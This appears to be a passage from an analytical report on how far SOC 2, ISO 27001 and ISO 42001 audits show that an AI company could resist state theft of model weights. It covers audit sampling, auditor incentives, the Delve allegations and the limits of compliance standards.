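The hypothetical firm of 3,000 would therefore get about 23 days of auditing. IT Governance gives the same figure from the 2015 edition and puts the fee at £28,750. The 2024 edition probably kept the same audit times. IAF (2024), the international association of accreditation bodies, lists changes to the audit-time annex, but they concern how to count people, multiple sites and extensions of scope. The website ISMS Directory also attributes the old figures for small companies to the new edition.

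The certifier adjusts the starting figure for complexity, so a firm with very sensitive information or many sites may get more days, while others get fewer. IT Governance says the minimum may be 70 per cent of the standard time, or about 16 days for this firm. Accredia requires certifiers to give detailed reasons for any reduction.

The 2024 edition also lets a certifier count people who do identical work as the square root of their number, depending on the risk of the work, according to European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*. If 2,500 of a company's 3,000 staff answered the same kind of support call, they could count as 50. The company's effective headcount would then be 550, which brings the figure down to 16.5 days.

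Under the 2007 rules, each annual surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit, and the renewal audit takes about two thirds as long. The audit firm Schellman gives the same fractions. The firm of 3,000 would get roughly 8 days of surveillance a year and then 15 days for renewal. Elevate Consult describes renewal as equally thorough as the first audit, which is hard to reconcile with a third less time.

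RAND's top category of attack, OC5, involves 1,000 people working for years. At 220 working days a year, one year of that work is 220,000 person-days, more than 9,000 times the auditor's 23. The comparison is crude, since the auditor has the client's cooperation and is not trying to steal anything, but it shows that nobody should expect the auditor to find what such an operation would.

A longer audit would help only a little if the auditor spent the extra days on more interviews and records. Even for SL3, a level meant to stop criminals and insiders, RAND calls for an elite outside team to attack the organisation, with substantial funding and access to its designs and code. For SL4, it adds deliberate attempts to get the weights out. ISO 27001 requires neither, although an organisation could choose to do both.

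### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

Some AI companies also hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which applies the same kind of management system to the development and use of AI. The organisation assesses AI risks and its systems' possible effects on individuals and society, and the standard's controls cover areas such as data quality, documentation and responsible use. ISO/IEC 42006 has set rules for certifiers conducting these audits since July 2025, according to Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Checklist*, and Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026) covers their accreditation in Italy. The standard's guidance on running AI systems lists model stealing as a threat to consider, but none of its controls sets a level of protection for model weights. The organisation again writes its own risk criteria, so the certificate provides very little evidence about whether a state could copy the weights.

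## What a clean audit implies about a determined attacker

Although neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies an attacker, a clean report or certificate could be indirect evidence that a company could withstand a state attack, because a company careful enough to pass might also be hard to break into. For this inference to hold, the controls would have to work nearly everywhere, not only in the auditor's sample, and cover the routes a state might use. Auditors would also need a reason to look hard, and companies that a state could break into would have to be less likely to get a clean result than companies it could not.

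### What a sample of 25 can miss

Suppose a company had to close 2,000 accounts last year as people left or changed jobs, and 40 of them, or 2 per cent, are still open. An auditor picks 25 of the 2,000 cases at random.

The chance that the first account picked was properly closed is 1,960 out of 2,000, or 0.98. If it was, 1,959 of the remaining 1,999 were also properly closed, so the chance for the second pick is almost the same. Multiplying the chances for all 25 picks gives the auditor about a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

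When the sample is small compared with the total, the calculation is simpler if every pick is given the same chance of being a failure. If a control fails at rate p, a random sample of n cases then contains no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Here that is 0.98^25, or 0.603, compared with the exact figure of 0.602.

| Failure rate | Accounts left open, out of 2,000 | Chance that 25 checks find none | Chance that 60 checks find none |
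|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 20 | 78% | 55% |
| 2% | 40 | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 100 | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 200 | 7% | 0.2% |

The AICPA's guide to audit sampling uses the same arithmetic in reverse to work out how often a control could fail despite a clean sample. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reprints the results. If 25 checks find no failures, and the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of trusting the control too much, the failure rate could still be as high as 11.3 per cent, or 226 open accounts in this company.

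An auditor who finds a failure may take a larger sample. Linford & Co says it typically starts with 25 cases for a population of 250 or more, expands to 40 after one failure and to 60 after another, and rejects the control after a third. Under these rules, a control that fails 2 per cent of the time would pass about nine times in ten, and one that fails 5 per cent of the time about half the time. Other firms may use different rules, and ISO 27001 auditors have no prescribed table of sample sizes either, according to the compliance company CertPro.

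### Why one failure matters more to an attacker

All of this is consistent with good auditing, because the auditor wants to know whether a control fails rarely enough to rely on. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for sampling in audits of listed companies' accounts, suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a control might tolerate a failure rate of 5 per cent or less, while one who also has other evidence might tolerate 10 per cent or more. The standard does not govern SOC 2, but the reasoning there is similar.

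An attacker needs only one failure to exploit. Suppose the company improves until it leaves only one account in a thousand open, a rate that would satisfy any auditor. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 accounts is open is still 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86 per cent.

The PCAOB standard explains why accountants can tolerate some control failures. A payment made without the required approval may still be proper, so the accounts are wrong only when a transaction both lacks approval and contains an error. Errors should therefore be rarer than control failures. This reasoning is much weaker in security, because an attacker can search for a user account that a control failed to protect and use it.

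An open account leads to a breach only if the attacker gets a working password, the account gives access to something useful, and no other control catches the intrusion. The sample of 25 provides no evidence about any of these conditions.

Software flaws put the defender at a similar disadvantage. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, a paper from 2001, imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find one bug. A defender with 10 million hours should find 10,000, but has only a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (The paper gives 100,000 and 10 per cent, which do not follow from its own assumptions. The corrected figures make the defender's position worse.)

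Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 times as much effort, which is still far less than the defender needs. A single fix might remove a whole class of bugs. Or the defender could make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely, which is close to what RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. An auditor who samples the company's update records does not find out whether it has done this.

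The formula (1 − p)^n also applies to repeated attacks. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail is only 12 per cent.

### Which attacks the audited controls cover

Testing every case would remove the sampling risk, but an auditor could still miss a problem by using the wrong procedure. In the PCAOB standard's example, an auditor who confirms the debts recorded in a company's books will not discover unrecorded ones. Likewise, checking all 2,000 leavers would not reveal a spy among the current staff.

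The table below uses RAND's nine categories of attack to show roughly how much the usual controls leave out. "Address" means the controls auditors commonly examine under SOC 2 or ISO 27001 target the main methods in the category, even if a state could defeat them. "Touch" means they deal with a few methods or with weak versions of them. "Leave out" means they have little bearing on most of the category. Neither standard follows RAND's list, so sorting the controls this way requires judgement, and a company could add stronger controls in any row.

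| Category of attack | Usual controls | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Compromising credentials | Address | Auditors examine password rules, two-step login and the removal of old accounts. |
| Running unauthorised code | Address | Updates, scans and malware protection deal with known flaws, but zero-days remain. |
| Bypassing the security system | Address | Configuration checks and access reviews can reveal exposed databases and forgotten ways in, but only within the scope. |
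| Undermining access control | Touch | Companies need rules for encryption and keys. Auditors do not search the products themselves for flaws or backdoors. |
| Physical access | Touch | Auditors check locks, badges and visitor records. They do not attempt a covert or armed break-in. |
| Supply chain attacks | Touch | Companies review their suppliers, but a review of paperwork is unlikely to reveal a product that a state has tampered with. |
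| Human intelligence | Touch | Background checks and limited permissions help against some insiders, but much less against a trusted employee whom a state recruits later. |
| AI-specific attacks | Leave out | Neither standard has a specific control against copying a model through its answers. General rules for software and suppliers help with some other methods. |
| Difficult access to data or networks | Leave out | Encryption protects tapped traffic. The usual controls do little about side channels or attacks on isolated networks. |

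The three categories marked "address" contain 11 of RAND's 38 attack vectors, and the controls have limits even there. Two-step login stops many criminals who have stolen a password, but RAND cites a phishing service, reportedly rented out for $400 a month, that can get around it. Zero-days can also stay useful for years. An earlier RAND study found that the median time between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it was five years.

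A security control can address recruitment by spies and still do little to stop it. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to be someone else and invent a story that suits the employee's beliefs, so the employee need not know they are helping a foreign power. Someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might hear an appeal for transparency, while another employee might think they are being paid to try out a new product. A background check at hiring would not prevent either approach.

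These gaps exist even though the standards address theft. The AICPA criteria define security controls partly as those that prevent or detect "theft or other unauthorized removal of information", which would include copying model weights. But controls can meet that definition without being strong enough to stop a particular attacker.

Even a very demanding evaluation can leave out something that a system's security depends on. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect cryptographic keys. It had the highest rating under FIPS-140, a US government standard, and its defences against tampering included wire mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluators had not examined the banking software that ran on it, which was supposed to stop any one person from extracting the keys.

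An attacker could get the device to generate two short keys and discover both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. The software then let the attacker join them into a longer key that it treated as strong, and use that key to export the bank's other keys in encrypted form. Since the attacker knew both halves of the longer key, they could easily decrypt the exported keys without having to defeat the mesh or the sensors.

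Trent (2026), in *Compliance Is the Enemy of Security*, calls what an auditor examines the "audit surface" and everything an attacker can reach the "attack surface". Trent thinks the two overlap less than most executives assume. The post is an opinion piece and does not measure the overlap, but the IBM device is a good example of the problem.

### How much a certificate should change an estimate

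A certificate can be evidence of qualities that the audit never examined, if companies with those qualities are more likely to pass. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change anyone's mind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the firms in some industry could resist a state. Because customers demand a certificate, 99 per cent of the resistant firms and 95 per cent of the others hold one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04.

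Out of 10,000 such firms, 500 are resistant. Of these, 495 have the certificate, and so do 9,025 of the other 9,500. A buyer who knows only that a firm is certified should therefore estimate its chance of being resistant at 495 out of 9,520, or 5.2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before seeing the certificate.

A missing certificate would be more informative in this industry. Only 5 of the 480 uncertified firms are resistant, so the estimated chance of resistance would fall to about 1 per cent.

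The same certificate can be much better evidence that a firm can resist ordinary criminals. In a broader hypothetical market of 10,000 firms, where certificates are less common, half of the firms can keep out ordinary criminals, and 90 per cent of these are certified. Only 45 per cent of the other half are certified, because firms that neglect updates and old accounts often fail audits or never attempt them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and a certificate raises the chance that a firm can resist criminals from 50 to 67 per cent.

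Now suppose that 100 of these firms can keep out both criminals and state attackers. Of those, 90 are certified, the same proportion as among the other firms that can keep out criminals. The chance that a certified firm can resist a state is therefore 90 out of 6,750, or 1.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent across all the firms.

The certificate helps a little here only because it removes some firms that couldn't stop criminals. Better auditing of the same basic controls would not help much more. If auditors certified every firm that could stop criminals and no others, 100 of the 5,000 certified firms, or 2 per cent, would be able to resist a state. To do much better, the audit would have to separate firms that can stop only criminals from firms that can also stop governments.

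Nobody has good figures for the real ratios, which probably vary by industry. But where almost every serious competitor is certified, the certificate does little to distinguish between them.

### Why weak companies can get the same certificate

The likelihood ratio depends partly on how easily a weak company can pass an audit, and economics gives some reasons to expect that weak companies often can. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't, so buyers will initially pay about $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers realise that only bad cars are on offer, the price drops to $1,000.

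When buyers cannot judge quality, the market attracts worse sellers and drives out better ones, which economists call adverse selection. Security has the same problem. A company that spends an extra $50 million on protection against spies may struggle to charge customers for it, because it can't easily show them the difference and a cheaper rival can make similar promises.

An independent evaluation is supposed to solve this problem by telling buyers which products are good, but it works less well when the seller chooses and pays the evaluator. Under the Orange Book, an American standard for secure computers, the government evaluated products that it would use itself. Under later schemes, including the international Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory. Anderson argues that this encouraged vendors to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the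 least or finish soonest. Laboratories that want their business therefore have a reason to be lenient.

Governments knew about the danger and required laboratories to have a licence, which they could lose for poor work. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one. They also reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

Vendors advertised the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their card PINs, as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The requirements included resistance to devices that record PINs. But researchers found that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case, hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs, and hide the recording device in a compartment at the back. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

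The researchers asked who had evaluated the terminal but couldn't find out, and nobody would give them the report. It turned out that a licensed laboratory had examined the terminal, but the government body that should have checked its work was never involved. The threat of losing a licence gives a laboratory little reason to be careful if nobody can identify it.

The comparison is imperfect because these schemes evaluate products, whereas SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover organisations. But in their audits, too, the company being examined chooses and pays the auditor. ISO 27001 certifiers at least answer to accreditation bodies, and accounting firms to peer reviewers. In May 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* described the AICPA's concern that some high-volume firms might be producing SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments and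 sample sizes. The AICPA told reviewers that looking at one engagement is often not enough, and that they may need to compare about five when they see a raised risk.

Auditors also have reasons to be strict. A scandal could ruin an audit firm's reputation, and large customers can refuse reports from auditors they do not trust. But these pressures work best when someone notices bad work. If a state copies a company's files and nobody finds out, the auditor's reputation does not suffer.

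Adverse selection can also affect who seeks a certificate. Anderson suggests, as a cynic's view, that the vendors keenest on Common Criteria were those who wanted to shift liability, satisfy due-diligence requirements or impress naive users. If companies with poor security were more eager for a certificate than those with good security, the likelihood ratio could fall below 1. Suppose that in the first invented industry only 90 per cent of the resistant firms were certified, while the figure for the others stayed at 95 per cent. A certificate would then lower the estimated chance that a firm is resistant from 5 to about 4.7 per cent. This is possible in theory, but data would be needed to show whether it happens.

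### States also use stolen passwords

The best counterargument is that government hackers often use the same methods as criminals. An intelligence service has no reason to use a valuable zero-day on a company whose administrator has a weak password. RAND cites a 2023 Google Cloud report that found state attackers consistently exploited weak passwords, which accounted for nearly half of all security incidents in Google Cloud customers' accounts. A group based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management and took tens of millions of records from background investigations. If audits make companies better at basic controls, they should prevent some state attacks.

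A certificate still has some value against states. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic security is important, and most of SL2 consists of doing the fundamentals thoroughly. Basic controls can also force an attacker to take more steps, each of which gives the company another chance to notice. They may make a state use a zero-day it would rather save, since each use risks revealing the flaw to people who could fix it.

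Whether better basic controls deter a state depends on how much it values the company's secrets. Roughly, an operation is worth attempting if its chance of success multiplied by the value of the secrets is greater than its cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of success is 10 per cent and that better controls raise the cost of an operation from $50,000 to $2 million. The secrets would then have to be worth more than $20 million to the state to justify an attempt, up from $500,000 before.

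That would protect many companies, but not one whose files were worth $100 million to the state, and the weights of a leading AI model could easily be worth more. RAND puts the price of a single zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million. Even the top price is a quarter of the budget for an OC4 operation and 0.25 per cent of the budget for an OC5 operation.

The evidence about passwords shows which methods states use when easy ones are available, but it does not show that they give up when a company blocks the easy ones. A state can still turn to insiders, whom RAND's SL2 does not cover.

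A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the basic controls are good, because the audit behind it uses small samples and has a narrow scope. Preparing for the audit also takes staff time. Trent argues that security teams put off important problems that don't correspond to a numbered control, because fixing an audit finding earns more credit. A company can avoid this by collecting the auditor's evidence automatically from systems it needs anyway. If it instead spends weeks gathering screenshots while an old server outside the scope goes without updates, the audit may make it easier for a state to break in by ordinary means.

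## Tests and investigations of auditors

Economic theory suggests that auditors will be lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Researchers have tested auditors in other fields by comparing their verdicts with independent measurements. A 2026 scandal raised similar questions about SOC 2.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure emissions.

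*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. This was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably making up numbers. The system did have safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

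The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In each region, they randomly assigned half the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
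- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution, especially the dirtiest plants.

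The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

The 29 per cent figure can't be applied to security audits, but the trial shows that licences, rotation and the threat of losing certification may not keep auditors honest when the client pays and nobody repeats their measurements. Clients also pay the auditors for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The bodies that accredit ISO 27001 certifiers mostly review files and sit in on audits, and auditors have reason to be more careful while they are being observed.

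Some of the Gujarat remedy would work for security. A second auditor could draw a new sample of departed employees and check whether the company had closed their accounts, which would expose a first auditor who never looked. But the second auditor could not check a company's rating of theft by a foreign intelligence service as "unlikely" the way another team can remeasure pollution two weeks later, because no instrument can measure whether that rating was right.

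### An online shop with 35 planted flaws

Payment-card companies require every business that handles card data to meet a security standard called PCI DSS. Large merchants need an on-site audit, but most online shops need only a questionnaire and a quarterly scan, in which a commercial service probes the website for weaknesses. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies set up, approves the scanning firms.

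For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested these scans on a working online shop they had built with 35 security flaws. A remote scanner could in principle find 29 of them, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six services, fixed only what each service told them to fix, and repeated the scan until the shop passed. All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

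| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

Scanners 1 and 4 had identical results because Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's technology, though it cost a sixth as much. The contracts prevented the researchers from naming the services.

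All six scanners missed seven flaws. The shop sent login details without encryption, allowed unlimited password guesses, accepted very short passwords and showed visitors its crash reports. Two login forms let an attacker send commands to the database (SQL injection), and a profile page let an attacker plant code that would run in other people's browsers (cross-site scripting). Scanner 2 found the two remaining flaws in the shop's own software, and no other scanner found either. Scanner 3 also missed every fault in the site's encryption and certificates.

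Some of these flaws are hard to find from outside. The scanners sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, so they did probe the site. The researchers also ran four general-purpose website scanners on the seven flaws that all the card scanners had missed. Two found none of the flaws, and the other two found one each.

All six scanning services also detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but four certified the shop anyway, so technical difficulty does not explain those failures. The paper's abstract says that all six services broke the council's scanning rules, but the body says that five did.

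Strict scanning can also annoy customers. Scanner 2, the most thorough, reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get their certificate. A real shop might have switched to a less strict service.

The researchers also built a gentler scanner and ran 17 of the tests on 1,203 live shopping sites. They found at least one flaw on 94 per cent of the sites, and on 86 per cent they found one that should have prevented certification. The most common disqualifying flaw, on 63 per cent of sites, was loading code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. No site had a database that accepted the default password. These results are weaker evidence about auditors than the results from the planted flaws, because the researchers assumed, without checking, that the shops had passed their scans. A site could also have developed a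 flaw after its last scan.

The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it had passed the paper to the companies that run its own tests of scanners. It said it regularly warns or removes scanning firms after complaints and changes its tests so that firms cannot learn the answers.

The experiment covered six cheap, automated services and no on-site audits, so it does not show that a SOC 2 auditor would have passed the same shop. It is still relevant to SOC 2 because auditors may accept a vulnerability scan as evidence that a company looks for its own weaknesses. An auditor who accepts a clean scan without asking what the scanner can detect may be relying on very weak evidence.

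### The Delve affair

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for getting through SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar audits. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023 after leaving MIT, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). It also joined Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups.

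In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's customers that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports had been open to the public. The email also claimed that Delve, not the auditors, was writing the reports. Kaushik told customers that "human error" had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and assured them their audits were valid.

In March 2026, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous post by someone who claimed to work for a Delve customer, made the accusations public. It alleged that the company invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and sent customers to audit firms that signed whatever they received. The post analysed 575 leaked files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports.

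DeepDelver's best-known figure, that 493 of these 494 reports were nearly identical, comes from counting how many contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. Other stock sentences, some with the same grammatical mistakes, appeared in 492 or 493. These counts are good evidence that the reports came from one template, but they don't measure how much of each report was the same, and using a shared template is not in itself fraud.

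The 259 Type 2 reports among the files are harder to explain. DeepDelver says they all had the same test procedures and conclusions, including a sentence with the same missing word. In all 259, the auditor supposedly could not test certain controls because the company had no security incidents, significant changes in key roles or departing customers.

It is very unlikely that all of this was true. If each company independently had a 10 per cent chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. Even if each company had only a 1 per cent chance, the chance that none lost one would be 7 per cent.

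The leaked files were drafts, so they might contain standard sentences that the auditor was supposed to replace after testing. DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed the text unchanged, and that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its system. To prove that the final reports were false, an investigator would need the signed versions and the auditors' working papers.

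In Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company denied the accusations. The two sides' accounts overlap more than their tone suggests:

| Subject | Allegation | Delve's reply | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reports | Delve copied one template for nearly every customer | Standard controls and auditors' own templates make overlap normal | Delve used templates |
| Auditors' conclusions | Delve wrote them before anyone tested the controls | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | Delve provided draft reports |
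| Evidence | Delve supplied records of meetings and checks that never happened | Customers must review and edit the templates | Delve supplied templates for board minutes and policies |
| Choice of auditor | Delve sent nearly all customers to firms that approved anything | Customers can choose any auditor, including from Delve's network | Delve had a network of audit firms |

Delve's reply did not explain why draft reports would already contain test results. The accuser, however, is anonymous and hostile to the company. The accuser also admits that their employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when Delve's software gave potential clients false answers. That admission makes the account somewhat more believable because it reflects badly on the accuser's employer, but it is not independent confirmation.

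Delve's position had shifted by early April. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and said the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", but he did not admit to fraud. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halting automation that interacted with auditors' work. These steps suggest real problems, although a company might take them just to calm its customers.

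The same statement said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. This is compatible with the December explanation, since someone could have maliciously copied a file that Delve had exposed by mistake. But the motives of whoever took the reports have little bearing on whether the reports were honest.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its public directory, and Kocalar confirmed that the two had "parted ways". Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by another compliance company, quotes a reportedly leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive said, "We have asked Delve to leave YC," and referred to founders needing to trust each other. Delve was also facing accusations of passing off another Y Combinator company's software as its own. It denied them, saying that the software's open-source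 licence allowed commercial use. Y Combinator's decision is therefore not a finding that the audits were false. UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator* reports that Insight Partners, which led a $32 million investment in Delve in 2025, deleted posts about the investment and then restored the main one.

The legal consequences are much less clear. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says that a class action followed, but it is a weak source for that claim. In May 2026, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* still described the accusations as allegations. The AICPA warned peer reviewers that month about identical SOC 2 reports, which is the same kind of conduct, but the warning was general guidance and not a ruling on Delve. Court records and the state boards that license American accountants would be better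 sources for the current legal position.

If the main allegations are true, some SOC 2 reports were worthless even as evidence of basic security. The allegations would be weak evidence about other auditors, since a firm that signs prewritten conclusions has not performed a SOC 2 examination.

### The reply that thorough auditors catch more

Auditors can reasonably object that critics should not judge their profession by its worst members. DQS, a company that certifies organisations to ISO 27001, makes a version of this argument in its account of a data leak at a supplier of recruitment software. The supplier held an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, and kept its certifications after the leak. DQS does not name the supplier or its client, a global company that used the supplier's chatbot to screen job applicants.

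Security researchers found a login page for the supplier's staff that accepted "123456" as both username and password. The account gave access to a test restaurant and had reportedly existed since 2018. Once logged in, the researchers could change the applicant number in a request and receive another applicant's details, because the system never checked whether the person asking had a right to see them. Up to 64 million people's information was accessible this way.

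DQS says thorough audits could have revealed some of the lax procedures behind the leak. It lists ISO 27001 controls on removing old accounts, using strong passwords, keeping real data out of test systems and setting security requirements for software. The standard covered the relevant subjects, but the supplier appears to have applied the controls badly. DQS sells audits, so it has an interest in saying audits would have helped, but much of its argument is convincing.

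Even a more careful audit of the usual kind might have missed the account, because a small random sample would probably not have included it. An auditor would do better to ask the supplier to search every account for common passwords, or to list every login page and explain why it exists. Finding the flaw in the applicant numbers would probably require changing one, which a competent penetration tester would try but an auditor reading policies would not.

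A good auditor using these methods could probably have prevented this leak. But the intruders only had to guess a weak password, so the case shows that better audits can stop amateurs. It provides no evidence that they would stop a state that bribed one of the supplier's engineers.

### Problems that remain after perfect compliance

An audit can also fail because the standard behind it is inadequate. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examines what could go wrong if an organisation followed every word of a standard and did nothing more. It covers American standards for tax records, payment cards and the electricity grid.

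Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, went through the standards line by line, with at least three reading each one. They discarded any problem they could not all agree on. They then asked four specialists to judge a selection of the problems, weighted towards the more serious ones. A specialist could confirm a problem from experience, call it plausible or reject it.

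| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Judged by specialists | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075, tax records | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS, payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6, electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The researchers rated three of the 148 problems as extremely high risk and 25 as high risk. Some of the others were mainly vague wording, such as a duty to act "when feasible" or a task with no deadline. But several could help a patient intruder. The tax standard did not require staff to check a backup for signs of intrusion before restoring it, so they might restore the attacker's access too. The card standard let a company pass with no security outside the part of the network that held card data.

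The electricity standard required operators to keep only the last 90 days of system logs, although skilled attackers can stay in a network for years. By the time an operator discovered such an intrusion, the logs showing how it began could be gone. The specialist on that standard, who had helped write the rules, confirmed this problem. He said many devices could not store more, and operators were reluctant to add a separate logging machine that might itself lead to fines.

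The specialists' verdicts are useful but limited. Only one or two people judged each standard, and the result of 36 out of 49 cannot be extrapolated to all 148 problems, because the selection favoured serious ones. Stevens and colleagues did not try to break into anything, and they read each document in isolation, though the electricity specialist pointed out that other rules in the same family covered some of the gaps. On the other hand, the tax standard's specialists rejected two problems that their own organisation had solved by doing more than the standard required.

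The researchers had a hard time getting anyone to fix the problems:

- The IRS, the American tax authority, sent only automated replies to nine approaches over three months.
- The card standard's authors had already drafted a change to the rule on network boundaries, and considered the comments on ambiguous wording.
- The electricity specialist promised to raise the findings at future meetings, but expected the next revision to take years.
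- US-CERT and MITRE, which help track software flaws, said that flaws in a compliance standard were outside their remit.
- NIST, the American standards institute, offered to use the findings in future revisions of its guidance.

The study did not cover SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which would probably produce a different list. They prescribe far less, so they are less likely to force a company into an outdated practice, but they also leave it freer to choose a weak one. All four specialists had seen auditors use a standard as a line-by-line checklist, even though NIST says compliance programmes were never meant for that.

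### What better auditing could change

Buyers and professional bodies could correct many of these failures by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests without warning, as in Gujarat. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, advised companies to get written confirmation that their auditors had designed and carried out their own tests. It also suggested asking how many clients an auditor takes on each year and whether the auditor has a business relationship with the software supplier.

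These reforms would make a certificate better evidence that a company's basic controls work. But even perfect audits of those controls would reveal little about how well the company could resist a state attacker, as the earlier example of 10,000 hypothetical firms illustrates.

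## Whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches

No large published study appears to compare breaches at organisations certified under SOC 2 or ISO 27001 with breaches at similar uncertified ones. If certified organisations suffered far fewer breaches, the weaknesses of security audits would matter less. The nearest evidence concerns other certificates, other audits and security tools, and most of it is about criminals, accidents or dishonest websites.

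### What researchers have measured instead

SOC 2 is hard to study partly because companies keep the reports confidential. For *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, Schoenfeld assembled by hand one of the first large datasets on SOC audits, the family that includes SOC 2. About 29 per cent of S&P 500 companies had a SOC audit, and those that managed data for corporate customers were more likely to have one. Schoenfeld studied who bought the audits and what they paid, but did not examine whether the buyers later suffered breaches.

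Research on ISO 27001 has a similar gap. Mirtsch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 125 certified German companies about their motives, obstacles and the effects they noticed. Since every company was certified, the survey cannot show whether certified companies do better than uncertified ones.

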